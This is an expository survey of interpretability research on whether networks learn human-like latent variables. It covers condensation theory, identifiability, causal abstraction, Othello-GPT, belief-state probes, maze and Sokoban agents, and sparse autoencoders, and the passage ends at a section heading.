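
A theorem about one latent variable is a modest start, because people have many concepts that cover different parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of latent variables. Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) by describing an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a fixed list, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. After a visitor has asked all their questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The score is the total amount of text fetched, and lower is better.

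In Demski's example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. Suppose the equations take up 20 pages, the rest of fluid mechanics 30, and the rest of population dynamics 10. The table shows how many pages a clerk has to fetch.

| Arrangement | Question on fluids | Question on populations | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 60 | 60 | 60 |
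| Two self-contained notebooks | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| A separate notebook for the equations | 50 | 30 | 60 |

The last arrangement serves every visitor at least as well as the others, and it alone gives the shared idea its own place. Ordinary compression is more like the single notebook. It makes the whole as short as possible, but a reader usually has to unpack everything to answer one question. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski calls the advantage of condensation "local relevance", meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

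Eisenstat's mathematical version uses probabilities, with entropies in place of page counts. The answers that visitors might want are the *given variables*, or givens, which can include concepts that someone already has as well as raw observations. The notebooks are latent variables. A latent tagged with every given contains what all the givens have in common, while a latent with a single tag contains the details of that given. A clerk who fetches a specialised notebook also has the more general ones, so the "conditioned" score counts only what each notebook adds to those.

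For any set of questions, the score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, the least information needed to describe them all. A system that reaches this minimum for every set of questions is a *perfect condensation*.

In the coin example, the two halves are the givens. One notebook has both tags and records the bias, and each half also has its own notebook for its flips. With ten flips per half, this arrangement exceeds the minimum by 0.32 bits when a visitor asks about one half and by 0.12 bits when they ask about both. The 0.32 bits are the redundancy error from the earlier table, because the visitor also receives the bias, which ten flips don't fully reveal. Without the bias notebook, the excess is zero for one half and 0.47 bits for both. Neither arrangement is better for every visitor, and no perfect one exists. With 100 flips per half, the excess is at most 0.00006 bits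 with the bias notebook, but almost a full bit without it when a visitor asks about both halves.

Eisenstat's comparison theorem shows that if two systems of latent variables both come close to perfect condensation of the same givens, they must approximately correspond. If both are exactly perfect, then for any set of tags, the notebooks in one system that have at least those tags together contain the same information as the notebooks in the other system that have at least those tags.

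Eisenstat's theorem assumes that both parties have organised their data well, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's result on natural latents requires of Bob only that his latent mediate. Eisenstat's theorem also covers many overlapping concepts and the private details that a natural latent leaves out. The two theories are otherwise closely related, and any natural latent can serve as the shared notebook of a simple condensation, as the bias did.

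Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, because it suggests a single correct way to represent the world. He is more interested in what different agents have in common. Demski remarks that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, since it also gives conditions under which only one set of latent variables is correct.

### What condensation leaves out

Demski doubts that condensation is yet a general theory of interpretability. Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed, so a notebook in plain English counts the same as an equally long one that takes a century to decipher.

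Demski also finds the rules for fetching notebooks artificial. Eisenstat's results depend on visitors asking several questions at once, but a request for the capitals of France and Germany could also count as a single question. Demski considers letting the clerk choose notebooks more freely by following instructions in a general notebook. The best arrangement is then to store a separate compressed answer for every question, with no shared concepts. He suggests that penalizing storage might bring the shared concepts back.

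In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for conditions loose enough to fit interesting data but strict enough to make the latent variables nearly unique. In his main worked example, the latents are the biases of a collection of dice, and each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. Every die contributes to many observations, so someone who sees enough observations can recover its bias. Eisenstat asks for examples that are "a bit less artificial".

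Ordinary scenes are harder. A description of a photograph might have one latent for a tree's position and others for its branches. It should be possible to infer the tree's latent without seeing any one branch. This works if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, but a large branch is a substantial part of the tree's shape, so the latent may be harder to infer without it.

Eisenstat's other test case is a random walk, a path in which each step goes up or down at random. Two people could summarise the same path by recording its height at different times. A few of one person's variables would nearly determine each of the other person's, though the two sets would not match one to one. If a network's variables are related to human concepts in this way, a researcher who looks for a single network variable for each concept will sometimes fail even though the network contains the information.

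### Why data alone do not determine the variables

Researchers in statistics and machine learning have long studied the related question of whether a single learner's data are enough to recover the latent variables. They call the variables *identifiable* if the data are enough, apart from harmless changes such as renaming. A *disentangled* representation has a separate variable for each factor that varies in the data, such as an object's size or colour.

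Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without further assumptions. A simple case shows why. In a set of pictures of a disc, let z₁ determine the disc's size and z₂ its brightness, and let them vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now define

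u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These variables are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and together determine the same pictures, but a change in size now alters both of them. A learner given only the pictures can't determine which pair produced them. Locatello and colleagues show that the same problem arises for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many replacements that fit the data equally well and in which every new variable depends on every old factor.

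The structure of real data and learning methods might still favour the right variables, so Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to produce disentangled variables. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without labels, the researchers could not reliably identify the good models, even when they reused settings that had worked on other data. They also did not find that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

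This is consistent with the theorem on natural latents. Anyone who knows u₁ and u₂ can calculate z₁ and z₂, so the two pairs count as the same latent variable under the translation theorem. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee covers which information two agents share, but not how that information is divided into variables. A researcher who wants to find a direction for brightness inside a network needs the division as well. Natural latents could supply it if size and brightness were each natural over different observables, and condensation could supply it if they had different tags. If every observation reveals both factors together, neither theory separates them.

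### What restores recovery

Later work identifies extra data or structure that makes recovery possible. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) treats concepts as linear functions of a model's latent variables, an assumption based on evidence that many networks encode concepts this way. The learner gets several datasets in which the concepts are distributed differently. About *n* + 2 suitable datasets are enough to recover *n* concepts up to a linear transformation. The experiments mostly use synthetic data, with a small test on a LLaMA language model.

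*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) relies on labelled classes and doesn't assume that concepts are linear. In its example, the class "shark" involves the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while "turtle" involves "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from the shark's concepts, but it can't isolate "ocean", which they share. If the classes vary enough, a learner can recover all the class-dependent concepts, except for their order and the scale on which each is measured. If the classes vary enough for only some of the concepts, the guarantee still holds for those. The guarantee requires the concepts to be independent within each class, and the complete set to be recoverable from each image.

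Both results depend on someone having supplied informative variation. The CoinRun agents lacked such variation because the coin's position stayed the same until the researchers moved it.

Language models receive no such labels, but Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, argue that predicting the next word can be enough to give their activations a useful form. They assume that hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values, generate both a passage **x** and the word that follows. If the model predicts perfectly and several other conditions hold, its final representation of the passage is approximately

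f(**x**) ≈ A[log p(**c** = **c**ᵢ | **x**)]ᵢ + **b**

Here **c**ᵢ runs over every possible combination of concept values, and the matrix A and vector **b** are the same for all passages. The representation is therefore a linear function of the log probabilities that a well-informed reader would assign to those combinations. This would help explain why linear probes often work. Liu and colleagues report results from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families that are consistent with the formula.

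Their conditions are demanding. The passage and the next word together must almost determine the concepts, and for certain sets of words, changing the word must hardly change the concepts' probabilities. The formula also doesn't guarantee that each concept can be recovered. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, far more than a typical representation has dimensions, so the matrix A can't be inverted in general.

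Experiments show that separating concepts is difficult in practice too. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tests feature-finding methods on known concepts. Most features respond to only one concept, but each concept is spread over many features. Steering with one feature often changes several concepts, even in idealised settings, so researchers cannot assume a feature that responds to only one concept will change only that concept.

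### Criticism of the natural abstractions work

One sympathetic critic, who had arrived at the same hope independently, studied an earlier version of Wentworth's mathematics in detail. The critic found Wentworth's intuitions promising but thought he had oversold the technical results. One theorem was meant to explain why a concept such as "window" captures what distant windows have in common, but it required infinitely many variables. The critic couldn't derive a useful version for the finite number of windows in the world.

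The critic also objected to a theorem about compact summaries of evidence. In a gas, for example, a few measurements summarise nearly everything that one region reveals about the others. The theorem assumed that such a summary existed and described the form it would take. The critic wanted to know when and why small summaries exist, and thought that assuming them came close to assuming the conclusion.

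Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper addresses the complaint about infinity with theorems that need only two observables and give explicit error bounds, so they can handle ten coin flips. The paper makes less progress on when summaries exist. It gives the condition two observables must meet for an exact natural latent to exist, but doesn't show how often this holds for windows or trees, let alone for human values. Wentworth and Lorell also argue, plausibly but without a theorem, that a system with limited capacity would tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables.

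The critic also guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit very many natural abstractions. A mind's architecture, training and goals would then determine which ones it used. If that's right, an AI system and a person could each have only natural abstractions and still lack many of the other's.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), written by someone learning the theory, objects that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, biased coins and trees, and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, which matter more for alignment. It adds that they are too vague about how the mathematics applies to their examples. The post proposes a standard set of test cases, including balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, dogs in general and a particular dog called Fido, monogamy, and consciousness.

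Readers suggested further cases that show why such tests could be informative. Chairs vary greatly in shape, but they all seem to be things one person can sit on. A system that never sits might have no use for the category. Another reader proposed honesty and asked whether an ant trap is dishonest. Most people would say it isn't, because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. The reader worried that a superintelligence might think of people in the same way. Unlike the temperature of a gas, both concepts may depend on the purposes and relationships of the agent using them, though neither example refutes the natural abstraction hypothesis.

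### From theorems to trained networks

No published experiment appears to have measured mediation and redundancy for a human concept and then checked whether the translation predicted by the theorems holds in a trained network. Kosoy criticizes Wentworth's account of values for leaving out learning, and a similar criticism applies here because the theorems describe agents who have already learned their models.

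The closest thing to a test came in 2026, when an independent researcher tried to compute a version of the condensation score for GPT-2 small, an early language model. The givens were the words at each position in a short passage. The researcher took features from the network's activations, turned each into a yes-or-no variable, and tagged it with the positions it carried information about. On 50,000 openings of children's stories, features from a sparse autoencoder scored better than the directions along which the activations varied most, and those directions scored better than random ones. The best autoencoder feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", so it carried information about all the positions at once.

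The first two methods ranked in the opposite order on another task, in which the network had to remember which of 50 words had appeared first in a list. The autoencoder used a separate feature for each word, so the few features that the researcher kept covered only a few of the words. The directions of greatest variation divided the 50 words into large groups and preserved more of the information. So the score can distinguish between methods, and the better method depends on the kind of variable. But the researcher did not test Eisenstat's theorem, which would have required checking whether two descriptions with good scores agree. That question remains open, especially since different sparse autoencoders often learn different features from the same network.

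Even a network that met every condition might not store the variable in a form that anyone could read. The translation theorem shows that a function g exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. For example, the product of two large prime numbers determines those primes, so the entropy of the primes given the product is zero, but finding them can still be impractical. Bob's record of 100 coin flips is a milder case. It determines the bias almost perfectly, but Bob may never have calculated the bias, so a search of his mind for a separate "bias" variable could find nothing.

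The theorems also leave out what agents want. Two gamblers can agree that a coin has a bias of 0.7 and still bet on opposite sides, because one hopes to win money and the other to lose it. Both have the same natural latent, and neither condition refers to their goals. Condensation also leaves out goals, since its questions are about facts. If a theorem showed that an AI system's latent variables determined the diamond's location, the owner would know that the information was there to extract, but not whether the system was trying to keep the diamond in the vault.

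## Experiments on small networks whose correct variables are known

A theorem can show that a network's activations determine a variable without showing where that variable is or whether the network uses it. Researchers can answer those questions most easily on small networks trained on games, puzzles or artificial data. They know the rules behind the data, so they can calculate each variable's correct value for every input and what should happen if that value changes.

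### Swapping a variable between two runs

Imagine a network that adds two-digit numbers. To add 27 + 64 by the school method, you add the last digits to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1, then add 2 + 6 + 1 to get 9, so the answer is 91. In 18 + 11, the last digits add up to only 9, so there is nothing to carry and the answer is 29.

Suppose a researcher thinks one part of the network's activations holds the carry. They record that part while the network works on 18 + 11. They then run the network on 27 + 64, overwrite the same part with the recorded values, and let the computation continue. If they are right, the network will add 2 + 6 + 0 in the tens column and answer 81 instead of 91. The reverse swap should change the answer to 18 + 11 from 29 to 39. Neither 81 nor 39 is the correct answer to either sum, so the network is unlikely to produce them just because the swap damaged it or copied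 over the other sum entirely.

This test is called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses it to define when an algorithm explains a network. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if each of its variables has a counterpart in the network's activations, and swapping the counterpart always has the same effect on the network's output as swapping the variable has on the algorithm's. The match is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

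Geiger and colleagues tried this on a logic task, in which a network judges whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT answered 88.5% of the hardest test questions correctly, and its internals partly matched the algorithm that generated the correct answers. A weaker network, which answered 46.3% correctly, showed no such match.

A variable need not line up with single neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. It should answer yes only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute

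h₁ = 0.94*a* − 0.34*b* and h₂ = 0.34*a* + 0.94*b*

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for every input. Now run it on *a* = 0, *b* = 1, but copy in the first neuron's value from a run where both inputs are 1. If that neuron held *a*, the network would answer yes. Instead h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60, the total is 1.54, and the answer is still no. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ does equal *a*, apart from rounding, and swapping that combination gives the predicted answer.

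Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for such combinations automatically by adjusting a rotation of the activation space so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted output. They applied it to a network that receives two pairs of objects and classifies the pairs as alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The method found one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, with 100% accuracy.

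It also scored 100% on a language model, for a variable that supposedly recorded whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The variable turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words. Each swap had transferred those representations, so a perfect score did not guarantee that the variable was labelled correctly.

### How flexible the map may be

A rotation is only one kind of map from activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof requires fairly mild conditions: the possible inputs must be countable, each layer must preserve all the information about the input and still be able to produce any output, and the network must have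 room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The proof works because an activation that preserves everything about the input also determines what any algorithm would compute from that input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the same thing and make every swap produce an activation that leads to the predicted output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

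The problem also arises in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names recur. With a flexible map, its interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. One model with 410 million weights began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while a rotation's score followed the model's performance more closely.

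Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network's outputs. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, a child who compares pairs of faces using a general variable for "these two are the same" should also succeed with pairs of arrows. Sutter and colleagues had already found that a flexible map can fail this kind of test. Its accuracy was low when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another.

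The main argument for restricting researchers to linear maps, such as rotations, is that later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. A linear map is therefore more likely to find variables in the form that the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't think linear maps are always the right choice. Some small networks that repeat sequences store symbols in a clearly non-linear way, although in 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to store a causal variable like this.

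### A carry that the network doesn't use

The restriction helps, but even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, the source of the sums 27 + 64 and 18 + 11, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. Rotations failed to find it, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, and swapping the values it found often raised or lowered the answer by ten, as predicted. Yet the model does not seem to use this "carry" when it adds.

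A made-up network shows how that can happen. Suppose its activation contains two numbers. The first, *d*, is 1 if the sum needs a carry and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second, *s*, is normally 0. The network adds ten to its answer if *s* is above 5 and subtracts ten if *s* is below −5. A researcher rewrites the activation as

*u* = *d* and *v* = *s* − 3*d*

which preserves all the information. For 27 + 64, *u* is 1 and *v* is −3. Swapping in *u* = −1 from 18 + 11 while keeping *v* fixed gives *d* = −1 and *s* = *v* + 3*u* = −6. The answer therefore falls by ten, to 81. The swap has worked exactly as predicted, although *d* has no effect of its own.

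Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. In Llama, the two directions were at right angles. Removing both reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions had no noticeable effect. This is strong evidence that the model's addition doesn't depend on the supposed carry, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers also used the same carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten. In another model, they found a supposed variable through which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

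A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a variable. It also matters how the researcher found the directions and whether the network's ordinary performance depends on them.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or any description of the board, and had to predict a legal next move.

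Its first choice was illegal in only 0.01% of positions. To test whether it had merely memorised games, they removed all games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, and trained another copy on the rest. This copy's first choice was illegal in only 0.02% of positions.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Non-linear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but about 26% of the time on a network with random weights, so the probes were not computing the board by themselves.

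To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board, researchers adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting both missing and extra moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit, and 0.06 for positions that can't occur in a real game.

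Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT stores the board in a linear form, although the poor results of the earlier linear probes had suggested otherwise. The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white, which is more useful because it predicts moves for both players. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty.

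The reason is that a disc's colour depends on two variables. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Then *m* × *t* is 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals this product in every case, so a linear probe will read colour poorly from a network that represents *m* and *t* separately.

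Steering was also simple with the right variable. Adding a single vector at each layer changed a disc's owner and reduced errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. A parasite feature is unlikely to explain this, because the probes were trained only to read the board and so had no opportunity to combine one direction with another that happened to produce the right moves.

But the board does not fully explain the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves.

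That account fits the first half of a game best. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network may have learned shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Steering the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors per position, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

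Later work repeated the main finding in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board even from a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the idea on seven types of language model, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence for it. These results fit the hope that different minds in the same environment arrive at the same variables, although Othello's variables are unusually clear.

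Li and colleagues also made a comparison that is relevant to goals. They trained another network on about 112,000 games between expert players, who were trying to win, and measured how much each square affected each network's choice of move. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too. Both networks represent the board, so finding that representation would not reveal which kind of play a network had learned. The difference appeared only when the researchers examined how each network used the board.

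### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly. More often, observations leave some doubt about the current state, and a good predictor has to track probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether networks do this. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The network receives only the symbols.

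An ideal observer holds a belief η, which is a list with one probability for each hidden state. After seeing symbol *x*, the observer updates it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting *x* while moving from one particular state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose a process has states A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its current state with probability 0.85, or each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer who initially considers the three states equally likely and then sees "A" will assign them probabilities (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If "B" comes next, these become (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Seeing "B" and then "A" instead gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so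 the probabilities depend on the order of the letters as well as how many times each appears.

A belief about which of three states a process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a three-state process called Mess3, these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small network on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The map's outputs formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned beliefs to inputs, the outputs collapsed to a point, so the fitting procedure alone had not created the fractal.

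An experiment with a second process showed that the network represents more than its next prediction. The process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Some of the 36 possible beliefs about this process give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The distances between the network's representations followed the distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and the differences between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). For this process, the researchers could recover the beliefs only by combining activations from all the layers.

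*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer, could build up these beliefs. It also notes that recurrent networks contain the same geometry, despite their different design.

Beliefs about real data could require far too many probabilities if each combination of values needed its own. Ten variables with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. If the variables are independent, 30 probabilities are enough, three for each variable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that networks learn to divide their beliefs in this way.

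Shai and colleagues did not test whether their network used the beliefs, and probes can recover beliefs even from an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states. Linear probes recovered the beliefs well from these transformers, but almost as well from untrained ones, and a simple record of the last four symbols was at least as good a source. Successful probing in these experiments was therefore no evidence that training had created the representation.

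In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran the missing causal test on Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network. They changed its activations to represent a different belief and checked whether its predictions changed as the formula requires. They compared an ordinary linear probe, a probe with a penalty on large weights, and distributed alignment search.

| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error in predictions after changing beliefs |
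|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Penalised probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe was the best at reading beliefs but by far the worst at changing them. Its directions were almost at right angles to those distributed alignment search found.

The explanation is in how a probe sets its weights. If the activations vary independently along several directions, the weight on each direction is

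*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, σ² is its variance, *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, while another hardly varies at all, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the second direction dominates. If λ/*n* is 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

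So the Mess3 network does use its beliefs, but the most accurate probe identifies the wrong directions in the activations. Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern for people's birth years in the language model Llama 2 7B. Swapping activations along the ordinary probe's direction did not reduce the error, while swapping along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved it.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

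Othello-GPT and the Mess3 network only make predictions. Agents that act in an environment allow a more direct test of whether a variable influences what a network pursues. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) studied a network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so training could not separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, as with the coin in CoinRun. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

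The network takes an image of the maze as input. Its middle layers consist of channels, which are grids of activations that roughly preserve the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese. They edited these channels by hand. They also performed interchange interventions, replacing the channels' activations with ones recorded in mazes where the cheese was somewhere else.

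Both kinds of edit could redirect the mouse, but only partly. When the replacement activations came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top-right corner instead. The channels therefore only partly determine where the mouse goes, and something else in the network still steers it toward where the cheese used to be.

This is a small, partial success for the idea of retargeting a network, but it doesn't show that the network has the general search process Wentworth's proposal needs. Someone who found the cheese channels could also make the same mistake as with the coin feature and conclude that the agent wants cheese, even after confirming that the channels affect its behaviour.

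### Plans in Sokoban

An agent that plays Sokoban provides better evidence of internal search. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined the agent, which had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers had not given it a model of the game or a procedure for planning.

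Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these directions show the agent's planned routes, and the researchers could see this plan develop inside the network before the agent carried it out. The process looked much like bidirectional search, which extends possible routes forward from the boxes and backward from their destinations until they meet. The network worked on many routes at once.

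They then edited the activations to represent a different plan, and the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The plans also emerged in training at about the same stage as the agent began to perform better when given extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect if it was using that time to plan.

This is closer than the maze network to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an optimiser, and it makes Wentworth's assumption about search more plausible for at least some networks. But different goals can produce the same plans. If every marked square in training had the same colour, an agent that aimed for the marks would form the same plans as one that aimed for the colour. Someone reading those plans could see where a box was about to go, and perhaps stop a harmful move, without knowing which goal the agent had. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plans but didn't try to replace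 its goal.

### Working without an answer key

All these experiments depend on knowing the right answers. Nanda and colleagues could label every square in millions of Othello positions. Emneby and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty by checking which value made interventions produce the correct predictions, so they had to know those predictions. Bush and colleagues could guess what a Sokoban plan might contain because people understand Sokoban. With this knowledge, researchers can show convincingly that a network contains a variable and uses it. They can't infer from these successes how often they would find the right variables in a system that nobody understands.

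Li and colleagues knew the exact state of the Othello board and still began by describing it in a less suitable way. If they had tried only linear probes for black and white, they might have concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board. In a language model, the equivalent of "mine" and "yours" could be a distinction that no one has thought to test.

Shai and colleagues expect similar difficulties with beliefs. For natural language, calculating the correct beliefs would be intractable, and there would be too many probabilities to fit in the activations without compression. One reader of their work proposed reversing the method by starting with a network trained on real data, looking for sets of activations with a fractal structure, and inferring from them which variables the network tracks. Another reader doubted that a network short of space would store a full set of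 probabilities. It might store only the most likely value and a measure of uncertainty, in which case the pattern researchers were looking for might not be there.

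## Searching language models for variables without labels

A large language model may keep track of thousands of things that nobody has listed, so researchers often have no labels for training a probe. They can instead use a method that takes only the activations and proposes a set of variables, then work out what each one means. This matters for inner alignment because a learned goal may be something that nobody suspected.

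### How a sparse autoencoder works

For several years the main method of this kind was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It turns an activation **x** into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

**f** = ReLU(W**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ + **c**

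Each **d** is a direction of length 1 that the SAE learns, and together these directions form its dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers, to allow for superposition. Training minimises the average of

L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes the SAE to use only a few of them at a time, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Neither term measures whether a feature is meaningful to humans. Researchers hope that if only a few concepts are active in any one passage, the description of an activation with the lowest loss will be in terms of those concepts.

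An example with a two-number activation shows why this could work and how it could go wrong. Suppose **x** = (3.2, 4.1), λ = 0.1, **c** is zero, and the dictionary has the entries "French" at (1, 0), "capital city" at (0, 1) and "Paris" at (0.6, 0.8).

| Features used | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 3.2, capital city 4.1 | (3.2, 4.1) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
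| Paris 5.2 | (3.12, 4.16) | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The single feature has the lower loss even though it reconstructs the activation less accurately. This is the right result if the network has a variable for Paris. But if later layers use "French" and "capital city" separately, the SAE has replaced two variables the network uses with one that it doesn't. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends on the activations, not on how the network uses them.

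### Dictionaries with millions of features

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied SAEs to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 most closely. Its features included ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences, and some of its features were not apparent from any single neuron.

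Researchers did not know whether the method would work on a large model. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, without supplying a list of concepts to find. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to errors in computer code, flattery and deception.

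The same work showed that the dictionaries were incomplete. About 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words). The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to the 2024 results, concluded that it was unclear whether the method could find a particular feature chosen in advance, or all the features in even one area, such as those relevant to safety.

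If a dictionary has no feature for a particular goal, a reader can't tell whether the model lacks that goal or the dictionary failed to capture it.

### Tests that lowered expectations

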